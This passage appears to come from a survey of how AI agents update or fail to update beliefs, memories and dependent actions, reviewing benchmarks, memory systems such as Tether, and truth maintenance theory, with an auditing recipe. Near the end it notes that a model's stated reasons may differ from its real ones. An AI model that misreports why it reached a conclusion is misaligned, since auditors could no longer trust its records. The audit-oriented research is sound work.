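*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) contains the most exact of these tests. In one task, the model sees triples of numbers marked yes or no and must list the rules that could still explain them. A program works out the correct list at every turn, so the test can separate three errors: changing the list when the evidence has not changed, failing to change it after a correction, and letting irrelevant text affect it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, made these errors in 47%, 60% and 84% of cases respectively. A case counted as a failure if any of its three runs went wrong. In a pilot with irrelevant text, three larger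 models, including GPT-5.2, had error rates between 20% and 47%.

Models also had trouble in ordinary conversations that involved no correction. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal them one piece at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the same pieces were sent in a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The models tended to guess missing details early and then rely on those guesses even after the user had supplied the real ones.

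Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and recovered much of the loss without using a more capable model. An auditor can accept either explanation, because in both the agent relies on an assumption that nobody gave it.

Newer models lose much less accuracy when the details of a problem arrive gradually. In the 2025 study, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on school mathematics problems. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) used problems from the same collection, and GPT-5.5 fell only from 99.0% to 96.0%. Its conversations were shorter, with three turns, but the earlier study had found large losses with only two. When the user explicitly changed two details, GPT-5.5 still scored 97.0%.

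Task switches were harder to handle. GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% after two switches to a related task, and 80.5% when gradual details, changed details and task switches were mixed. On database questions, Tack and colleagues restated the user's correct current request at every turn, which raised GPT-5.5's score after task switches from 65% to 75%. It scored 80% with a single message, so losing track of the request explains only part of the drop.

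### Old notes beside new ones

Agents with a memory store have a further difficulty, because the store often keeps the old version of a fact alongside the new one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured the effect on 74 questions. They gave each model four numbered statements, the latest version of a fact and three irrelevant statements, and told it that later statements replaced earlier ones. Then they replaced one irrelevant statement with the old version of the fact. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. In every new error, the model gave the old value.

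The old values often matched common knowledge. In one case the memory first names Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and later names Thomas Kyd. Both models answered "Kyd" when the old statement was absent, so knowledge from training can't explain the errors by itself, but it may have made the models more likely to use the old statement when it was present. Knowledge from training would not favor the old value of a changed delivery date in this way.

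Dates can mislead a model too. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models the current value of a fact from an authoritative source, together with an outdated note. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored a plain outdated note but always followed the most misleading version, which made the note look newer than the source. Dating the note just one day later sharply increased errors.

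Trusting the later date is a reasonable rule, so the error is partly due to a misleading date. Agents can easily create misleading dates themselves. If an agent copies last month's registry result into a summary today, the summary has today's date even though nobody has checked the certificate since last month. An auditor should test for this by planting at least one old fact in a recently written note.

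### Missed consequences

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of whether an agent recognizes what follows from an update. It contains 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark invalidates an earlier one without openly correcting it. In a direct conflict, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the new remark changes one fact, which undermines another. For example, if a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg, the assistant should stop planning a cycling commute.

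A language model generated the pairs of remarks, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers then placed each pair in a long chat history, up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), among unrelated conversations. They tested each scenario with three separate queries, 1,200 in all:

- A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A request with a false premise, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day.
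- An ordinary task that depends on the change, such as planning this week's commute.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% overall. The breakdown shows where it and three other models failed:

| Conflict and query | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct conflict: question | 92.0% | 76.0% | 41.0% | 35.0% |
| Direct conflict: false premise | 30.0% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
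| Direct conflict: task | 71.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% | 29.0% |
| Propagated conflict: question | 69.0% | 42.0% | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| Propagated conflict: false premise | 14.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Propagated conflict: task | 55.0% | 23.0% | 23.5% | 17.0% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 31.3% | 22.4% | 15.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23 points lower on the plain question when conflicts were propagated rather than direct. That gap is the best available estimate of how often a strong model of early 2026 could detect a change but fail to infer its consequences.

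Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of direct conflicts when asked outright, but resisted a false premise in only 30% of them. If an auditor's question assumes the old belief, as in "Why is this supplier the best choice for delivery by 1 March?", the agent will probably accept it.

Some of the propagated conflicts are debatable. In one, a user settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The answer counted as correct is that the user has moved away, but a careful assistant might wonder whether the user was on holiday. The grader and the top-scoring model were both Gemini models, though the grader agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time.

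Models often answered wrongly even when they had the new evidence. A memory tool called LightMem retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the direct questions, but the answer was still wrong in 56.1% of those cases. Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that reviews old memories whenever new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, higher than that of the best unaided model.

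### Acting on the old belief

Asking an agent what it believes is a reasonable way to start testing it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined decisions that depend on one unknown yes-or-no fact and found that the probabilities models stated were relatively good measures of the beliefs behind their choices, especially in highly capable models. Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to act inconsistently with what it says it believes. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of the direct conflicts in STALE when asked, but took the change into account in only 39% of the matching tasks.

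Agents can also ignore the results of their own actions. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) measured the beliefs of agents in simulated physical environments before an action, after it, and after they observed the result. In the cases it describes, the agent formed a strong false belief as soon as it acted. Observing the result changed that belief only slightly, and the agent still used it to plan its next step. A purchasing agent might similarly assume that its cancellation went through and overlook the error message.

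*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on strong models. It tested 15 models on 600 office and computing tasks in which other agents' reports were outdated or contradictory. In one example, another agent uses old data to report that a software deployment succeeded, while the live dashboard shows it failing. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 28.7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 completed about 25%.

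A task counted as complete only if the agent met every requirement, so these low figures do not mean that the models usually believed the false reports. GPT-6 Astra met 66.8% of the individual requirements. Many failures came at the end, when agents forgot to release a shared file or hand over to a colleague. The stronger models generally checked the dashboard.

A comparison within the benchmark comes closer to measuring the gap between knowing and acting. The 15 models together passed 28.1% of tasks that only required investigating a conflict, and 11.0% of those that also required fixing it. In control scenarios, pass rates hardly differed between the same positions in the sequence. The estimate of the net loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 7 to 29 percentage points. The instructions also told the agents that there was a contradiction, which a deployed agent would have to notice for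 itself.

### Withdrawing actions when the dependencies are known

An agent might miss a consequence because it never worked out what depended on what. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the model an explicit list of dependencies. Each scenario contains several prepared actions and the premises behind them, such as a current certificate or an approved budget. Events then invalidate some of the premises. At each step, the model must choose one of eight responses for every action, such as proceeding with it, withdrawing it or resuming it, and fixed rules determine the correct choice.

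The main measure is withdrawal recall:

recall = actions correctly withdrawn / actions that should have been withdrawn

It never exceeded 0.06. In the largest set of scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B withdrew 15 of the 372 actions that had lost their support, and Llama-3.1-8B withdrew none. Only one of 3,150 episodes was fully correct, although to be fully correct the model also had to report every illegitimate event, such as a forged permission, as soon as it arrived.

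The three models were small and open, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Abouzahra ran them in compressed form with short replies. An auditor therefore cannot use the results to predict how GPT-6 Astra would do. Some of the errors may also come from difficulty with the long instructions and the required output format. Training the smallest model on similar cases raised its recall to between 0.63 and 0.86, so its size was not the only obstacle. Even so, putting a list of dependencies in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will use it.

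A good score on the benchmark can be misleading. In 34 cases, an action lost one source of support but kept another, as "eligible" does when only the registry lookup fails. None of the three models wrongly withdrew any of these actions, but a model that withdraws almost nothing would pass this test without checking what each action depends on.

### What synthetic tests show about deployed agents

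Researchers invent these cases so that they know the right answer. In a real company's memory store, nobody has a complete list of which notes are out of date. However, a benchmark score is not an error rate for a deployed agent. Every scenario in STALE contains a conflict chosen to be hard to spot, and nobody knows how common such conflicts are in ordinary work, so a score of 55.2% does not mean that 45% of an agent's working beliefs are stale.

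Deployment can be easier or harder than these tests. A real agent can look up the registry again, whereas Hu and Ramachandran supplied the current value as fixed text. But Chao and colleagues planted only one conflict in each history and filtered out other remarks that might have affected the answer. Abouzahra supplied both the dependencies and trustworthy labels showing which events were authentic. Laban and colleagues think their simulated users were easier than real ones, because the conversations always ended with enough information to solve the task.

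The model's age also matters. Frontier models of late 2026 rarely contradict themselves on clear questions, and GPT-5.5 already handled explicit changes of detail with little difficulty. We can be less confident about propagated conflicts, because the strongest result above comes from a model from February 2026. Newer models may have improved a good deal, but an auditor should test the agent before relying on that.

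### A recipe for testing an agent

The supplier case needs only six planted changes, each made to a fresh copy of the agent and its memory store:

| Planted change | What should change | What should stay |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier moves delivery to 1 April | "On time", the choice and the order | "Eligible" |
| A carrier reports that the supplier's port is closed until April | "On time", the choice and the order | "Eligible" |
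| The registry lookup turns out to concern another company | Belief A | "Eligible", the choice and the order |
| The registry lookup and the inspection report both concern another company | "Eligible", the choice and the order | "On time" |
| A second copy of the 1 March email arrives | Nothing | Everything |
| An unrelated supplier loses its certificate | Nothing | Everything |

If an order is still only a draft, cancelling it or flagging it for review would be a suitable change. The last two rows are pure controls, and the third tests whether the agent keeps a belief that still has support after one of its reasons is withdrawn.

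After each change, the auditor should ask about the belief directly, make a request that presupposes the old belief, and set an ordinary task that depends on it. Each test should use a separate copy of the agent, because one question may alert it to the next. To help explain a failure, the auditor can run two baselines, one without the old note and one with all the current facts in a single message. If the agent also fails the second baseline, the task may be too hard for it.

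To measure self-contradiction, the auditor repeats a question under unchanged conditions and reports how often the answers are incompatible. The other three failures occur at successive stages, so each failure rate should be calculated only from cases where the agent passed the previous stage. For example, the rate of missed consequences should exclude cases where the agent never registered the new date.

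Two further rates cover the whole set of beliefs. A leak is a belief left in use after its support has failed, and an over-withdrawal is a belief taken out of use although it still has support:

leak rate = leaks / beliefs that lost their support

over-withdrawal rate = over-withdrawals / beliefs that kept their support

An auditor needs to measure both leaks and over-withdrawals, because an agent can avoid every leak by abandoning all its beliefs, or avoid every over-withdrawal by keeping them all. Each case also needs repeated runs. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and found a gap of about 50 points between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction.

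## Recording beliefs and the reasons for them

An agent needs a record of what its plans depend on, so that when a delivery date changes, it can also update the plans based on that date. With a language model, no explicit rule supplies the reasons for a belief, so someone has to decide which reasons to record. Those decisions limit which mistakes the agent can later undo.

### How small a unit to record

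Each record should hold the smallest statement that could be false on its own. Suppose an agent records in a single note that a supplier is certified and delivers by 1 March. If the delivery date changes, the agent can rewrite the note, but a plan that cites the note doesn't show which part it relied on. With one statement per record, the plan can cite the date, the certification or both.

Most memory systems use less predictable units. According to *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026), they usually cut the history into turns, sessions or topics and have a model extract the key facts from each piece. The extraction prompt in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) lists four kinds of unit (entity, event, episode and fact) and includes an instruction not to mix several meanings in one. An episode covers several steps and their outcome, which helps an agent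 recall how a task went, but if one step is false, the whole episode is in doubt.

Short statements lose detail, so the agent should also keep the original material. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents free to retain, delete or consolidate their memories kept the original episodes by default and outperformed agents that had to consolidate. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) says that agents benefit from compact memory, but accountability requires a record of each item's source, when it was valid and what it later influenced.

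In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much an agent loses when its memory omits a piece of evidence. Their agent can reuse some earlier work if the work is complete, reuse an audit if its receipt is valid, and release a joint product if both conditions hold. Each condition holds half the time. A wrong decision about the work or the audit adds 1/4 to the loss, and a wrong decision about the release adds 1/2. With no history, the lowest possible expected loss is 3/8. A memory that records only whether the work is complete lowers it to 1/4, and reading the archived receipt as well lowers it to zero. A link to the receipt therefore lets the agent recover what its memory leaves out, provided someone keeps the archive.

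### Which beliefs count as assumptions

The writer has to decide how far back to trace the reasons for a belief. The supplier agent could stop at "the supplier is certified", at "the registry returned 'certified' on 3 February", or further back at "the registry is reliable". Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, points out that neither truth maintenance nor the AGM theory fixes which beliefs are basic, so the choice can depend on the purpose.

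For an audit, it is usually best to trace the reasons for a belief back to an observation, because someone can repeat the observation or find a fault in it. If an agent looks up a supplier's certification and records only "the supplier is certified", an auditor who later learns that the lookup was for another company will not know which belief to correct. The record should also give the date of the observation, not just the date of the note.

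It is easy to overlook that a note saying a supplier is "reliable" assumes the company's definition of reliability at the time the agent wrote the note. *MemShift* (2026) examined three existing formats for portable memory and found that none recorded which versions of the definitions a conclusion depended on. Its own records also identify the writer, so an auditor who discovers a fault in one model could find the notes that model wrote.

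### How to record alternatives and defaults

Doyle writes a justification as a triple:

(I, O, c)

Here c is the belief that the justification supports. The *inlist* I contains the beliefs that must be *in*, and the *outlist* O contains those that must be *out*. A derived belief is *in* if at least one of its justifications meets both conditions and the chain of support is not circular.

"Eligible" has two justifications, ({A}, ∅, eligible) and ({B}, ∅, eligible), where ∅ is the empty set. With some invented dates and file names, its complete record could look like this:

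```
belief         eligible: supplier 4417 meets the certification rule
label          in
justification  J1   inlist: A   outlist: none   recorded 3 Feb
justification  J2   inlist: B   outlist: none   recorded 5 Feb

assumption A   the registry returned "certified" for supplier 4417
               observed 3 Feb      original: lookup-12
assumption B   the inspection report lists supplier 4417 as certified
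               dated 20 Jan, read 5 Feb      original: report-31

writer         model and version, session number
```

The record needs no list of the conclusions that use "eligible", because a program can find them by searching the other records' inlists.

Now suppose the writer stores A and B as one list, ({A, B}, ∅, eligible). The two versions agree until exactly one certificate fails:

| What fails | Two justifications | One list |
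|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Eligible" is in | "Eligible" is in |
| Only A | "Eligible" is in | "Eligible" is out |
| Only B | "Eligible" is in | "Eligible" is out |
| Both | "Eligible" is out | "Eligible" is out |

If each belief has one list of reasons and needs all of them, a bad registry lookup makes the agent drop "eligible", the choice of supplier and the order, although the inspection report still supports all three. If any one reason on a list were enough, the agent would correctly keep all three in that case. But it would also keep its choice of supplier after learning that the parts will be late, even though "choose this supplier" requires both "eligible" and "on time".

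The outlist handles defaults, which the agent believes because nothing says otherwise. It would record its trust in the promised delivery date as:

({C}, {the supplier has missed dates before}, on time)

When the agent learns of a missed date, it stops believing "on time", even though the email is genuine. An auditor who had only C on record would find that C still holds and could not explain the change.

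Defaults make the record harder to interpret. If an agent uses supplier X unless it is using Y, and uses Y unless it is using X, either choice is consistent with the record. A belief whose only justification is its own absence has no consistent label. Doyle's program tried to pick a set of beliefs close to the one it already had. An auditor may therefore need the saved labels as well as the justifications to reconstruct an agent's state.

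### Who writes the record, and when

Software can write part of the record by logging everything the agent read before it reached a conclusion. This takes little work and doesn't rely on the model to report its own reasoning, but *MemShift* warns that such a log only approximates what the conclusion actually depended on. An agent may read forty records and use two, and the log cannot show which two it used or whether either would have been enough without the other.

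A model can record dependencies more selectively, but it may leave some out. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) looks for support beyond the sources the writer attached to a memory, and checks memories against the interaction history before admitting them to the store. People can also mark the dependencies, as they did for Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but this is hard to sustain for an agent that continually writes notes. A model's stated reasons may also differ from its real ones, a problem the next section discusses.

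The best time to write down a reason is when the agent draws the conclusion, because the evidence is still in its context window.

### The objection that reasons are not worth keeping

Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people do not keep track of their reasons and should not try. As Feldman (1989) summarises in a review of the book, people cannot remember most of their original justifications, so a theory that required them to would make them give up most of their beliefs. Harman thought people should drop a belief only when they come to believe that their reasons for it were no good. He was also concerned that keeping every reason would clutter the mind with "an incredible number of mostly perceptual original premises" and all the steps in between (quoted in Millgram 1991, *Harman's Hardness Arguments*).

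Psychologists had already shown that beliefs can outlast their evidence. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave students false feedback about their performance on an unfamiliar task, then explained that the feedback had been random. The students' impressions of their ability could persist after the explanation. Harman took findings like this as a sign that people do not track justifications. An auditor would count it as a fault if an agent kept a belief in this way after its evidence had been withdrawn.

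In *The dynamics of belief systems*, first published in 1990, Gärdenfors argued that tracking the sources of beliefs uses a lot of resources and is seldom worthwhile, because justifications are rarely withdrawn. He was considering computers as well as people. He also hoped to recover reasons from *entrenchment*, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant one should be to give them up. On one definition he discussed, α is a reason for β if giving up α would mean giving up β too.

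Doyle replied to both in 1992. People may prefer a program that reasons differently from them if it works better, so human psychology does not settle how to build one. Harman's rule is also easy to write as a default. Give each belief α the justification

(∅, {α has been directly challenged}, α)

and it stays in until someone challenges it. On cost, Doyle noted that Gärdenfors had given no figures. Without outlists, the time needed to update the labels grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. With outlists it can grow exponentially, but so can the time needed to revise beliefs from a fixed ranking. And a ranking that captured every reason would need updating whenever the reasons changed.

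Doyle was defending his own invention, but his strongest point applies to the supplier case. Giving up either certificate, A or B, leaves "eligible" in place because the other still supports it. By the definition above, neither certificate is then a reason for "eligible", so an auditor working from the ranking would conclude that "eligible" had no grounds. Later philosophers also objected to leaving reasons out. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue that no account of revision can work without the arguments that support the beliefs. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) traces problems in the usual reading of AGM to its failure to consider the difference between derived and non-derived beliefs.

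Harman's critics allowed for some beliefs whose original evidence has been forgotten. Feldman points out that people who have forgotten why they believe someone is governor can still reason that they are usually right about prominent politicians. An agent could keep an old note on similar grounds if its records give the source's past accuracy as the reason. Doyle distinguished recording reasons from always acting on them, so a company can keep the record for audits even if it allows its agent some unsupported beliefs.

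The memory limits Harman describes mostly do not apply to a disk, but they do apply to a context window. Millgram notes that tracking reasons is hard for people but easy to program, while measuring the overall coherence of a large set of beliefs is probably intractable even for computers. Gärdenfors's claim about the drawbacks and benefits of tracking reasons needs to be tested by measurement, and a system called Tether now provides measurements for one kind of work.

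### Tether: recording reasons when the agent reaches a verdict

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* studies agents that verify objects such as software libraries before publishing them. An agent usually has the facts behind its verdict in context when it concludes that a library has passed. If one of those facts later fails to hold, the agent learns of it in another session, from a notice that mentions only what failed.

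In one history, the agent verifies a library that uses a model, which relies on a signing key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key's owner has revoked it. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent finds its note that the library passed verification, which was true at the time, and publishes it. A more capable model would not solve this if the agent retrieved nothing about the key. The retrieved text would be the same whether or not the key had been revoked, so the model would have to check again or guess.

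Tether makes two changes to an ordinary memory of short factual notes. After each session, a writing model receives the transcript and about ten retrieved records, and updates the store. When it records a verdict, it also lists the exact versions of the objects the verdict rests on in a field called `derived_from`. Later, before the agent reads its memory, a program follows these links through the whole store, without ever showing them to the agent. The program shows a verdict as unknown if anything upstream has failed or is unsettled, or if the store mentions a newer version of something upstream.

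The researchers tested Tether on FALLOUT, a generator of artificial work histories in software, research and manufacturing. An object v passes only if there is nothing wrong with v itself and all the objects it rests on, u₁ to uₙ, also pass:

pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ)

The agent can use a tool to check whether an object currently passes, but each check has a cost. Under its instructions, the agent must reuse what its memory establishes, keep the number of checks low and never publish a failing object. The main dataset contains 60 artificial worlds and 2,903 decisions about whether to publish an object. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna wrote the memories and made the decisions.

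With plain notes, the agent published 1.2% of the objects that had themselves failed, but 55% of those one link downstream of a failure and 71% of those three or more links downstream. The average for downstream objects was 62%. With Tether, that average was 0.3%, or 4 of 1,364 objects. The agent made 2.54 checks per request, 37% fewer than the 4.05 it made when it verified everything.

| Memory | Failing downstream objects published | Checks per object |
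|---|---|---|
| None (verify everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain notes | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Plain notes, discarding all verdicts after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Discarding every earlier verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but required 32% more checks. In a real company, where failures keep occurring, this method would require verifying almost everything.

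A larger window helped much less. When both the writer and the agent saw the entire store of plain notes, the agent still published 25% of the failing downstream objects. Even in the ordinary setup, the agent sometimes had a record of the upstream failure in view. In 318 such cases, it relied on an outdated verdict without checking, and it published 199 of those objects.

The existing memory systems Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti do not record what a verdict depends on. Graphiti can mark an old fact as invalid when a new one contradicts it, but a revoked key does not contradict a statement that a library passed. In over 99% of affected cases, A-Mem retrieved text that named the failed object. The agent was fairly safe with A-Mem and Graphiti mainly because it rechecked so often. On a smaller dataset, when the researchers told the agent to trust its memory, it published 37% of the failing downstream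 objects with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, compared with 12% with Tether.

These experiments also answer part of Gärdenfors's question about overhead. Each link took about 80 bytes to store. Writing the links increased the writing model's token use by 21%, and following them took less than a millisecond per request. Compared with verifying everything, the whole memory system saved tokens overall once a check used more than about 5,400 tokens, or 1,600 if the agent reused the same history for many more requests. However, FALLOUT plants failures in every history, so it does not measure how often reasons fail in ordinary work.

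Harman's worry about clutter does apply to the context window. Storing all the reasons worked well, but the agent did better when it didn't have to read them. When the researchers showed it the upstream records and left it to work out the consequences, it published 2.6% of the failing downstream objects and used 55% more prompt tokens.

FALLOUT does not test alternative justifications. Its rule joins every dependency with "and", and `derived_from` is a single list in which everything must hold. Tether would therefore withdraw "eligible" if the registry lookup alone failed. Tether also marked as unknown 9.6% of the passing verdicts that were still correct, because something upstream had a newer version. The agent then had to check again every time it needed one of these verdicts. This is acceptable when a check is available, but an agent cannot always repeat an inspection or an interview.

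### When the writer misses a reason

In the main dataset, users stated each dependency in the same message that asked for verification, and the writer captured 99.8% of them. Real conversations are less tidy. In a 20-world variant, some dependencies arrived in a session of their own:

| When the dependency arrived | Links captured | Failing downstream objects published |
|---|---|---|
| With the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
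| One verification session before | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| Two verification sessions after | 65.8% | 22.1% |

When the dependencies came before the verdict, the writer captured all 274 links whose supporting fact was among its retrieved records and none of the 52 whose fact was not. When they came afterwards, it had to add them to the existing verdict, and it missed 74 of 236 even with that verdict in view. This was partly because it was prompted to make an update only when a record's standing changed. Better retrieval and a better prompt might recover many of the missing links. The 22.1% rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only a few worlds.

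When the researchers supplied the true links, the overall downstream rate in this variant fell from 9.1% to 0.2%, so almost all of the danger came from recording. They also deleted links at random from the main dataset. If p is the chance of losing each link, an object d links from a failure loses at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

When p was 5%, 10% and 20%, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of the failing downstream objects. False links led to extra checks but hardly affected safety. A writer that is unsure whether a fact mattered should therefore include it if checking takes little effort.

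Weaker writing models missed failures as well as links. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as both writer and agent, Tether only reduced unsafe downstream publications from 78% to 30%. Missing links accounted for 210 of the 411 errors, and the other 201 involved failures that the writer never recorded. Qwen overlooked 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, compared with 1.7% for gpt-6-luna. It also published 24.4% of the objects that had themselves failed when it used Tether, compared with 8.8% when it used plain notes. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a more capable open model, the downstream rate fell to 0.6%.

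A replay of 24 real security advisories for the Go programming language gave similar results. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for affected versions to be rechecked, Tether prevented every unsafe downstream publication, while plain notes allowed 62%. When the user pasted the advisory in passing, the agent published about two thirds of the directly affected versions, whichever memory it used. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* advises verifying everything if an agent's links are incomplete and it must avoid even one failure. Other repair systems avoid the recording problem by assuming that someone declares the dependencies.

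### Grounded Continuation: eight ways to update the record

Tether records one kind of conclusion, a verdict from a verification tool. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, attempt the same for conversation in general. A language model, which they call the Interpreter, translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations. A conventional program then applies them to a map of claims and their dependencies:

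| Operation | Effect on the record | Supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Adds an active claim with no dependencies | "The registry lists them as certified." |
| Hypothesise | Adds an active claim and its supports | "They can probably deliver on time." |
| Support | Adds evidence to an existing claim | "The carrier has confirmed a slot." |
| Undermine | Marks an active claim as weakened | "Their last shipment was late." |
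| Revise | Marks a claim as abandoned | "No, that was another company." |
| Expand awareness | Introduces a new possibility | "What about customs?" |
| Resolve | Marks a claim as settled | "Agreed, we'll use them." |
| Question | Adds an open question | "Why is the price so low?" |

Before the agent makes a new statement, the program follows the dependencies of the matching claim. The statement is *grounded* if the claim and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, are active or settled. This check takes time proportional to the size of the map and requires no further calls to a language model.

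The map has the same trouble with alternatives as Tether. "Support" adds new evidence to the claim's list, and the claim holds only if every item on the list does. If the agent derives "eligible" from the registry and then adds the inspection report as support, the claim becomes easier to lose. An engineer could avoid this by recording "eligible" twice, once for each certificate, because the program doesn't merge records of the same claim. But "choose this supplier" would then need two records as well, and so would every conclusion that depends on it.

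He and colleagues first gave the program updates in structured form, so it did not have to extract them. They compared it with ordinary retrieval on ReviseQA, the logic puzzles with changing facts, and on MemAB-FC, a stream of numbered facts in which later entries replace 35% to 40% of the earlier ones:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval | Qwen2.5-7B, verifier | GPT-4o, retrieval | GPT-4o, verifier |
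|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, first two edits all correct | 35.6% | 54.4% | 50.8% | 62.8% |
| ReviseQA, all seven edits correct | 14.9% | 20.2% | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| MemAB-FC, one fact needed | 46.3% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| MemAB-FC, several facts needed | 4.0% | 64.2% | 13.0% | 73.8% |

The gains on MemAB-FC are large, but the verifier hid superseded facts and followed links between the people and things in the remaining ones. A memory that reliably marked old facts as replaced might achieve much of the same improvement, so the gains are not mainly evidence for the value of recording reasons.

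GPT-4o then extracted every update from the raw text. On ReviseQA, accuracy changed by no more than 2.3 percentage points. On the two shorter MemAB-FC streams, it changed by no more than 1.5 points for the three models tested. The Interpreter issued a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 ReviseQA steps that retired a relevant premise.

This is partly because the changes in these benchmarks are explicit. BEAM, a set of long open-ended conversations, is closer to an agent's real work and has no structured updates. The verifier averaged 0.249 and retrieval 0.202 on questions where the conversation had later revised some of the evidence, but they scored about the same when all the evidence was still valid.

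He and colleagues also wrote a 13-turn conversation in which three engineers debug a system failure, and compared the Interpreter's operations with the correct ones. With full definitions and a summary of the current map, Claude Sonnet 4 chose exactly the right set of operations for 63% of turns and GPT-4o for 52%. On the four turns that changed the status of a claim or introduced a new possibility, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 30% of the time and GPT-4o 50%. Newer models would probably do better, but one short scripted conversation is too little evidence to generalize from. Before relying on such a record, a company should mark the dependencies in a sample of its own agent's conversations by hand and count how many the record captures.

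## Checking that the recorded reasons are the real ones

An agent's record can include every dependency that anyone mentioned and still be wrong about why the agent believes something. In the main tests of Tether, users stated each dependency, so there was little doubt about what a verdict depended on. When a model draws its own conclusion from several sources, the model has to report the reasons itself.

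Builders of classical systems could assume that the recorded reason for a conclusion was the real one, because the program that drew the conclusion also wrote its justification. They could also assume that the same inputs would produce the same conclusion, so anyone who doubted the record could remove an input, run the program again and compare the results.

A language model guarantees neither. Its stated reasons can omit what influenced the answer, as the hint tests showed. It also samples its output, so a second run on the same inputs may produce a different result. *MemShift* makes the second point by comparing models with build systems, which recompile the parts of a program that a change affects. Marking results as out of date works well in build systems because rebuilding is deterministic. Wang and colleagues add that a model must infer, from ordinary language, how new evidence bears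 on old memories.

The main gap between the classical theory and its new use is that an agent's recorded reasons may not be its real ones. After recording justifications, a truth maintenance system only calculates over them. This calculation is as exact for an agent as it was for a circuit program, but if a justification is false, the system will withdraw or keep the wrong beliefs without any sign of an error.

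### Receipts that predict what survives

Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, tested recorded reasons in a knowledge graph, a network of facts about named entities that an agent can use as memory. To build the graph, Claude Sonnet extracted claims from the abstracts of 300 cancer papers, 61 of which had actually been retracted, and merged names that referred to the same entity. Software then applied fixed rules to derive more facts, and the model wrote summaries of groups of related entities. The finished graph had 24,381 items, including 165 merges and 59 summaries.

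For each item *a*, the model had to write a support label in the same call that created the item. Choudhary also calls this a receipt, which is the clearer word here because a truth maintenance system's labels are *in* and *out*. A receipt is a set of alternatives:

L(a) = {S₁, …, Sₘ}

Each support set Sᵢ contains source statements that, according to the model, are enough by themselves to produce *a*. If someone deletes a set of statements D, the item survives when at least one support set is untouched:

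*a* survives D if Sᵢ ∩ D = ∅ for some i

In the supplier case, correct receipts would be:

L(eligible) = {{A}, {B}}

L(choose this supplier) = {{A, C}, {B, C}}

If the registry lookup A fails, both beliefs still have support, because {B} and {B, C} don't include A. If the delivery email C fails, "eligible" still has support but the choice does not. Receipts can therefore express alternatives that Tether's single list cannot. They have the same form as de Kleer's labels, except that the model asserts the sets and no program computes them.

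A support set that omits something necessary can cause a leak. A missing alternative set or a set with an unnecessary member can cause an over-withdrawal. Choudhary's program keeps at most eight sets per item, which can add over-withdrawals but not leaks.

### Deleting the evidence and asking again

An auditor can test a receipt because it implies a prediction. Choudhary took every merge and summary whose receipt mentioned a deleted statement, showed the model its earlier conclusion and the surviving evidence, and asked five times whether it would still reach that conclusion. Choudhary counted the conclusion as alive if the model said yes at least four times, dead if it said yes at most once, and undecided otherwise. The scores exclude undecided conclusions.

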